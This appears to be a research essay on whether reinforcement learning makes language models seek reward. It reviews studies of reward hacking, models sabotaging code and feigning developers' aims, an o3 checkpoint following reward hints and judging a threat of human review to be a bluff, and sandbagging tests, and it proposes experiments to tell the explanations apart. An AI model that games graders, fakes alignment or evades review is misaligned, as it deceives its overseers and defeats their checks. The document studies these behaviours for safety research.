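*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that learned to exploit flaws in Anthropic's coding environments. Learning these exploits made the model behave worse elsewhere, including by sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. Safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved on tasks that involved using tools.

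The difference between settings doesn't tell us whether the model had one motive for coding and another for conversation, or a single interest in reward. A model interested only in reward would also behave differently in the two settings if it had learned that graders of conversations reward good behaviour and graders of code can be fooled. Because reward-seeking can vary with context, Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

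*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared several settings by building eight tests in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers wouldn't want. Only three involved programming. In one of the others, the model worked in customer service and had to give each customer a link for rating the conversation. The test measured whether the model withheld the link more often from angry customers than from satisfied ones.

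They tested four pairs of publicly available models, in which the second model was the first after training with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the second model exploited the tests 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in the programming tests but 43% in the others. If a model had exploited both kinds of test 10% of the time before this training, those increases would take it to about 40% in programming and 14% elsewhere.

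Programming made up much of these models' training, which may explain the difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that exploitation could increase more in other settings once training covers more kinds of task. If so, more varied training would spread the behaviour, but not necessarily by producing a general motive. A model could instead learn separate habits for exploiting programming tests, customer ratings and sales quotas.

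Greater ability also explains part of the increase. The earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in the more complicated tests to exploit them, so a model with the same motives but better skills would have scored higher.

### Does exploiting a test mean wanting reward?

In December 2025, Turner replied to findings like these by arguing that "reward hacking" covers two different things. A model may seek reward for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that calculates it. Or it may do what the task literally asks in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answers. Turner argues that almost all the cases researchers have observed are of the second kind, and that they don't show that the model cares about reward. This fits Turner's older point that training on reward need not produce a model that aims at it.

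Turner also doubts that a model's written reasoning can show whether it values reward in itself. A model that writes that it should do something to get a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating how people write about AI, or wanting reward for some further purpose. Only a model that values reward in itself would contradict the original argument. As evidence against models valuing reward this way, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led Claude towards changing its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

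The July 2026 results answer part of this, because the researchers changed the model's belief about the grader and measured its behaviour rather than relying on what it wrote. The late o3 checkpoint switched its coding style when the grader's supposed preferences changed. Neither loose talk about reward nor a fixed habit of exploiting tests would cause that switch. At least in programming, the checkpoint's choices depended on what it believed the grader wanted.

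A model that cared only about finishing tasks would also have broken its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, because doing so both finished the task and earned the supposed reward. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty provides stronger evidence of reward-seeking. It broke its promise only 9% of the time, so it usually left the task undone even though it had learned that the company's leadership wanted it completed. This is close to the choice Turner considers decisive, between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting reward.

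It still doesn't meet Turner's standard. An honest model would also keep a promise, and the documents may have reminded the model of honesty, although the other copy read about honesty just as much. Turner asks for the preference to hold in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks and to arise from ordinary training. Turner also wants to see the model try to influence the reward signal, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it. The o3 experiments used a few similar scenarios and didn't test for tampering.

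The results from Højmark and colleagues support the claim that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about what will earn reward. Turner's argument never ruled this out. The researchers don't try to establish why the model seeks the grader's approval, so whether reward has become the model's main aim is still open.

### More environments, or only more training?

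If the argument from diversity is right, a model trained in more varied environments will seek reward more. The o3 results instead compare earlier and later checkpoints of one model, which became more responsive to its grader as training continued. The later checkpoint had more practice, was more capable, and may have been better at working out what graders reward. Any of these could have caused the trend, even if the variety of tasks never changed.

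The contrastive method partly controls for the ability to work out what graders want, because the documents tell every checkpoint what the grader prefers, and the checkpoints recalled this about equally well when asked. The method does less to rule out capability as an explanation. A more capable model may be better at seeing how a fact about graders applies to its task, and no experiment has compared equally capable models that differ only in how varied their training was.

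Other results suggest that a large effect doesn't require great variety. Redwood Research trained its test-exploiting models only on programming, yet the grader gap in one of them rose by 53 points. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes small language models that learned to exploit a single toy environment, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. Researchers then tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. One model's rate of exploitation there rose from 3% before this training to 38% afterwards. Another's was still 3% after the examples but reached 17% after reinforcement learning. The *Countdown-Code* experiments measured exploitation, not beliefs about graders, but they show that training in one environment can be enough for exploitation to spread to another set of tasks.

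Researchers have studied how the number of training environments affects skill. *RLVE* (2025) compared four models, trained on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments under otherwise identical conditions. The more environments a model trained on, the better it did on 50 environments it hadn't seen. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 problems from a single environment with training on 20,000 from four. The model trained on four environments did better on mathematics problems, which weren't part of its training.

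No published study appears to do the same for reward-seeking. These experiments can't substitute for one, because a model could do better in unfamiliar environments by understanding the tasks, predicting the graders, or both.

Holding the total amount of training fixed would also leave a complication, because a model trained in more environments would get less practice in each. Suppose two models each make a million attempts, one spread over 10 environments and the other over 1,000. The first gets 100,000 attempts in each environment and the second only 1,000. If the second sought reward more, variety might have strengthened a general motive, or the model might have had too little practice in any one environment to develop good narrow habits. Giving both models 1,000 attempts per environment would remove that difference, but the second would then have had 100 times as much training.

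## Which experiments could tell the explanations apart?

Simulated evolution is easier to control than the training of a language model. Researchers can set exactly how often a proxy fails and what each creature can observe, run the simulation for thousands of generations, then rerun it with one thing changed. In some ways this makes the claim about animals easier to test than the one about language models, even though nobody can rerun the evolution of real animals.

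### Evolution in four worlds

In a simple version, creatures choose what to eat, and their choices affect how many young they leave. Each creature inherits a taste for several foods. It may also inherit exceptions, such as an aversion to sweet things that smell of almonds, which work like the cockroaches' patch. A few creatures also inherit a general drive to do whatever they expect will leave the most descendants. Having this drive reduces the number of young they leave by a small, fixed amount.

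In stable worlds, each food affects reproduction the same way in every generation, apart from a few recurring exceptions. In varying worlds, foods keep becoming harmful in new ways, so no inherited list of exceptions stays useful for long. In half the worlds of each kind, creatures can also see a fairly reliable sign of how many descendants each choice will bring.

To find out what has evolved, the researchers make a popular food harmful in a way that none of the creatures' ancestors encountered, and show every creature the sign of harm. Creatures with the general drive should refuse the food, while those with only likings and exceptions should eat it.

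| World | Stability explanation | Information explanation | Supply explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, no sign of descendants | Proxies persist | Proxies persist | Proxies persist |
| Stable, with the sign | Proxies persist | General drive spreads | Proxies persist |
| Varying, no sign | General drive spreads | Proxies persist | Proxies persist |
| Varying, with the sign | General drive spreads | General drive spreads | Proxies persist |

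The supply column assumes that the general drive has to arise by mutation. The researchers would therefore run each world twice, once with no founders that have the drive and once with the drive in 1% of them. If the drive spreads from 1% but never arises by mutation, supply was the obstacle.

The break-even calculation suggests a different pattern from these pure forms of the explanations. Suppose the proxies fail in 2% of choices in stable worlds and 20% in varying ones, with a loss of 10 each time, and the general drive loses 0.5 on every choice. If the sign reveals four in five of the failures, the drive avoids an average loss of 0.16 per choice in a stable world and 1.6 in a varying one, before subtracting the 0.5. Without the sign, it avoids none. The drive therefore comes out ahead only in the varying world with the sign. If the simulation gave the same result, it would show that the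 drive needs both variation and information to have an advantage.

The supply result would be the least trustworthy, because it depends on how the programmers encode the drive. In a population of 10,000, a drive that needs one mutation with odds of 1 in 10,000 appears about once a generation. If it needs three such mutations at once, it appears about once in 100 million generations, though accumulating them one at a time would be faster. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for a real brain.

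Two of the simulations described earlier come close to parts of this design. Singh and colleagues' simulation has no worlds where fitness is hidden, and it doesn't compare stable worlds with varying ones. Bailey's has a changing environment, but none of its creatures has a drive for descendants, so such a drive can't spread. A good start would be to add that drive to Bailey's simulation and run it with and without a visible sign of descendants. Even a clear result would show only what each condition does. To find out which condition was missing in human prehistory, researchers would need to estimate how often people's drives failed them and what people could have noticed.

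### Varying tasks and graders separately

A study of language models has to specify which kind of diversity it varies, because different kinds can have different effects that a simple count of environments would hide. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) did this with simpler agents. It varied the number of layouts, object assignments or topologies (underlying structures) one at a time, keeping the rest of the world fixed. More variety of any kind gave agents a better start on a second set of tasks, but only more topologies clearly helped them on the first set after they had trained on the second.

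An experiment on reward-seeking would need to vary the tasks and the graders separately. It might use four training runs, one for each combination of 10 or 1,000 kinds of task and 1 or 50 graders. Every run would start from the same model, last a million attempts, and use tasks that the starting model completes about 40% of the time.

The graders also need to be equally faulty in every run. Otherwise, the runs with more graders might produce more reward-seeking because their graders made more mistakes. For example, the graders in each run could reward something the user didn't ask for in 10% of episodes. With one grader, the fault would always be the same, such as extra marks for length. With 50 graders, one would give extra marks for length, another for brevity and another for a confident tone, and the model could work out from the task which grader it faces.

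In the run with many tasks and one grader, situations vary but incentives stay the same. The model needs many skills, but a single narrow aim, such as writing at length, earns whatever extra reward the grader's faults offer. In the run with few tasks and many graders, the model soon knows the tasks well, but what earns the extra reward keeps changing. If reward-seeking grows because narrow aims keep failing, it should grow more in this second run. If it grows more in the first, varied situations must matter in some other way, perhaps by making the model better at recognizing that it is in training.

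When total training is fixed, a model trained on more tasks gets less practice at each, and saved checkpoints help with this problem. The thousand-task model gets 1,000 attempts at each task over a million attempts in total. The ten-task model has had the same practice per task after 10,000 attempts, and the same total training after a million. If the finished thousand-task model seeks reward more than the ten-task model does at both checkpoints, neither practice per task nor total training can explain the difference by itself.

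The researchers would then test each model on new tasks, using contrastive finetuning to change its beliefs about what graders and users want.

| Test | Reward-seeking | Kludge | Intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new kind of grader has an arbitrary preference that users oppose | Follows the grader | Shows no consistent preference for the grader | Follows the users |
| Familiar tests are present, but the model believes they don't affect the score | Ignores the tests | Tries to pass them | Does the task as asked |
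| The model discovers an exploit unlike any in training | Uses it if it expects reward | Usually overlooks it | Doesn't use it |

Ignoring the grader doesn't prove that a model is pursuing the intended goal, because it may have forgotten what it learned about both the grader and users. A model pursuing that goal should also change its behaviour when its beliefs about users change.

Researchers can also count how often a model looks for its grader, which doesn't require planting any beliefs. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late o3 checkpoints opened grading scripts or ran similar searches in up to a third of samples on some evaluations. Habit could also produce these searches, so the count would be most informative in environments where the grader isn't in any of the usual places.

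The same comparison could work for exploits. *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* suggests that a model with only three exploits to learn will memorize them, while a wider range might force it to learn a general way of finding exploits. In that case, a model trained on 50 exploits should find a new one much more readily than a model trained on three for just as long.

### Starting with small models

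Four large training runs would be expensive. *Physics of RL* instead proposes experiments on small language models, where researchers can set the important quantities as well as measure them. Its author thinks that trying to test the toy model on existing training runs would be "hopelessly difficult", because nobody could study its assumptions one at a time. The plan has four steps:

1. Find or build environments in which reasoning about the grader earns more than local skill does.
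2. Fine-tune the model on examples of this reasoning, so that it occurs often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.
3. Train in each environment separately. Check whether the reasoning spreads along an S-shaped curve, and faster where its advantage is larger. Then measure how far the reasoning and the local skills transfer to other environments.
4. Train in several environments at once, and check whether reward-seeking can now take over from a lower starting rate.

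The last step tests the claim about diversity directly, but the transfer measurements in the third step may be more informative, because they would test the toy model's assumption that reward-seeking transfers at least as well as local skill.

No results from this plan seem to have appeared by late 2026. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides the closest evidence on transfer. It describes models trained on four games with different weaknesses, including one that allowed tampering with the reward. The models often learned to exploit the games, and what they learned transferred to other games in "structured but limited ways". This limited transfer looks more like overlapping habits than one general motive, though the games tested whether models exploited weaknesses, not what they believed about graders.

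Small models may also show too little reward-seeking to study. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI couldn't get high rates of hacking from any reinforcement learning run it had the resources for. Many of the apparent hacks were real attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed. EleutherAI switched to fine-tuning models on examples of exploits.

The second step of the *Physics of RL* plan gets around this problem but makes the result harder to interpret. If researchers teach a model to think about graders, they can test whether training strengthens the habit, but not whether it would have arisen by itself. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) found that what reinforcement learning amplified depended on how they had prepared the starting model. It would help to repeat the experiment at several starting rates. If reward-seeking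 takes over from a rate of 1% with one environment, 0.1% with ten and 0.01% with a hundred, the trend gives some idea of what would happen in an unprepared model.

Larger models have the opposite problem, because they may reason about graders before the experiment begins. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader. Researchers should therefore compare each model with its own starting point, and preferably start with a model that has had no reinforcement learning. A commenter on Højmark and colleagues' results suggests filtering the pretraining text to find out which data produces a model's concept of a grader. This would be the nearest equivalent to removing the general drive from the founders of a simulated population.

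### Rewarding something arbitrary

Another test is to reward behaviour that nobody would otherwise want, such as mentioning a river in every answer. Almost any model will learn to do this with enough training, so the test measures how quickly it learns. Researchers could give one copy of the model documents describing the real rule, a second copy documents describing a false rule, and a third copy neither. A reward-seeker that learns the real rule from the documents should start mentioning rivers almost at once. If all three copies take equally long, beliefs about reward aren't guiding the behaviour.

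*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* is the closest published experiment. It tested checkpoints from o3's capabilities training by putting hints in their prompts, but didn't train them on the hints. The model could follow its instructions or output an odd number, which a hint suggested would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model, under every wording of the instructions tested. It also followed hints about a "score" or "grade", but not hints with a negative label like "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't simply using any conspicuous clue.

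The late checkpoint decoded a hint written in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable. It sometimes followed the hint even when told in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a human would review its reasoning if it did. In some cases it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

This is good evidence that the checkpoint strongly tended to follow signs of reward, but weaker evidence about why. In the comments, one reader argues that a model trying to keep its influence would avoid such a blatant hack, so the checkpoint was probably close to a pure reward-seeker. A reply points out that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that the developers secretly wanted the hack. A company also wouldn't retrain a model heavily over misbehaviour this minor, so even an influence-seeker might risk it.

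A more capable model may also recognize the test, which can reverse the result. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned like a reward-seeker, deciding to follow users' preferences because it thought graders would reward that. Its answer was therefore the same as that of a model that only wanted to help.

### When planted beliefs go wrong

Contrastive finetuning reduces this risk by keeping the grader's preferences out of the prompt, but it doesn't always instill the beliefs as intended. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the team that developed the method, explains that with too little training the model can state the planted facts but doesn't bring them up while working. With too much, it starts producing text in the style of the documents during tests.

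The team also tried to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its abilities if it scored too well on a benchmark, to see whether it would deliberately score badly. It sometimes scored badly, but because it believed the unlearning had already happened and it could no longer do well. Someone who looked only at the scores would have wrongly concluded that it was underperforming on purpose.

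The team also tried a faster method, training a model to imitate a copy of itself whose prompt described the false facts. The model picked up the facts quickly but also learned that they were fake. The team recommends comparing the original and finetuned models on a large, varied set of unrelated prompts to find changes that the planted belief doesn't explain. It hasn't yet done this.

Suppressing a model's internal representation of the grader, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, doesn't require the model to believe anything false. But that model's system card, quoted in a discussion of Højmark and colleagues' work, reports that making training environments look more like ordinary use changed some of the same coding habits while reducing grader awareness modestly at most. Something besides grader awareness was evidently affecting those habits.

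### Offers the model has reason to believe

Redwood Research's honest tests could distinguish a reward-seeker from an influence-seeker, but only if the model believes the offer. *Being honest with AIs* points out that models have good reason to be suspicious, because people control what a model sees and remembers and routinely test models with invented scenarios. It proposes that developers adopt a policy on when they will be honest with AI systems, and keep to it.

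A model may refuse an offer of reward because it doesn't seek reward or because it doesn't trust the offer. Suppose a model can earn 1 point by doing its work normally or 10 points by accepting a strange offer. If it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the developers will honour the offer, accepting is worth 0.5 points on average, so even a pure reward-seeker would refuse. At the same odds, an offer of 40 points would be worth 2, and a pure reward-seeker should accept unless the larger promise makes it more suspicious. Researchers could vary the size of the offer, after honouring many small ones to build trust.

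The size of a reward seems to affect how models behave. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* reports that models' rate of misaligned behaviour varied with the amount at stake, and that models responded differently to possible gains than to possible losses. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 often remarked that the dilemma was constructed, so the author treated its results as inconclusive. *Making deals with AIs* describes an attempt to start with short-term rewards, so that a model doesn't have to trust a promise about the distant future.

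Developers could also promise full marks whatever the model does. A model that exploits tests to get reward would then have no reason to exploit them, while a model that does it out of habit would carry on. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes this as a safety measure, in which developers would give a model a desire for a high score and then satisfy it when the model is in use. Like the other offers, this promise works only if the model believes it.

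*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* tested the idea with prompts that told the model whether it was in training, in deployment or already guaranteed its score. The approach could reduce exploitation outside training, but only after preliminary training. Without that, the model exploited tests just as much outside training as during it. Because the researchers were trying to create the motive, their results don't show what ordinary training produces. Telling models from the four training runs that their score is guaranteed would be more informative.

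None of these tests shows whether a model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests changing a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term goals. If reward is only a means, the model should lose interest in graders it believes can't affect those goals.

### The results that would matter most

In the evolutionary simulation, the most surprising result in favour of the stability explanation would be the general drive spreading in a varying world where creatures can't see which choices lead to descendants, because by the break-even calculation it shouldn't. The most damaging result would be the drive dying out in a varying world with good information, even when some founders had it and it was only a slight disadvantage. Variation would then favour something else, such as curiosity or better-tuned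 likings.

For language models, the strongest evidence that diversity produces reward-seeking would come from the run with few tasks and many graders. The model would have to follow the arbitrary preferences of an entirely new kind of grader, against users' wishes, and do so more as the number of graders in training increased. This result would be especially convincing if the starting model rarely thought about graders and the run with many tasks and one grader showed no such effect.

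The strongest evidence against the idea that variety produces reward-seeking would be finding that a model trained on many tasks and many graders follows new graders no more than a model trained on few of each. This result would count only if the model recalled its planted beliefs while working, could predict what an unfamiliar grader rewards, and showed no sign of recognizing the test. Its training would also need to have included graders with mistakes it could exploit, because otherwise reward-seeking would never have earned it any extra reward.
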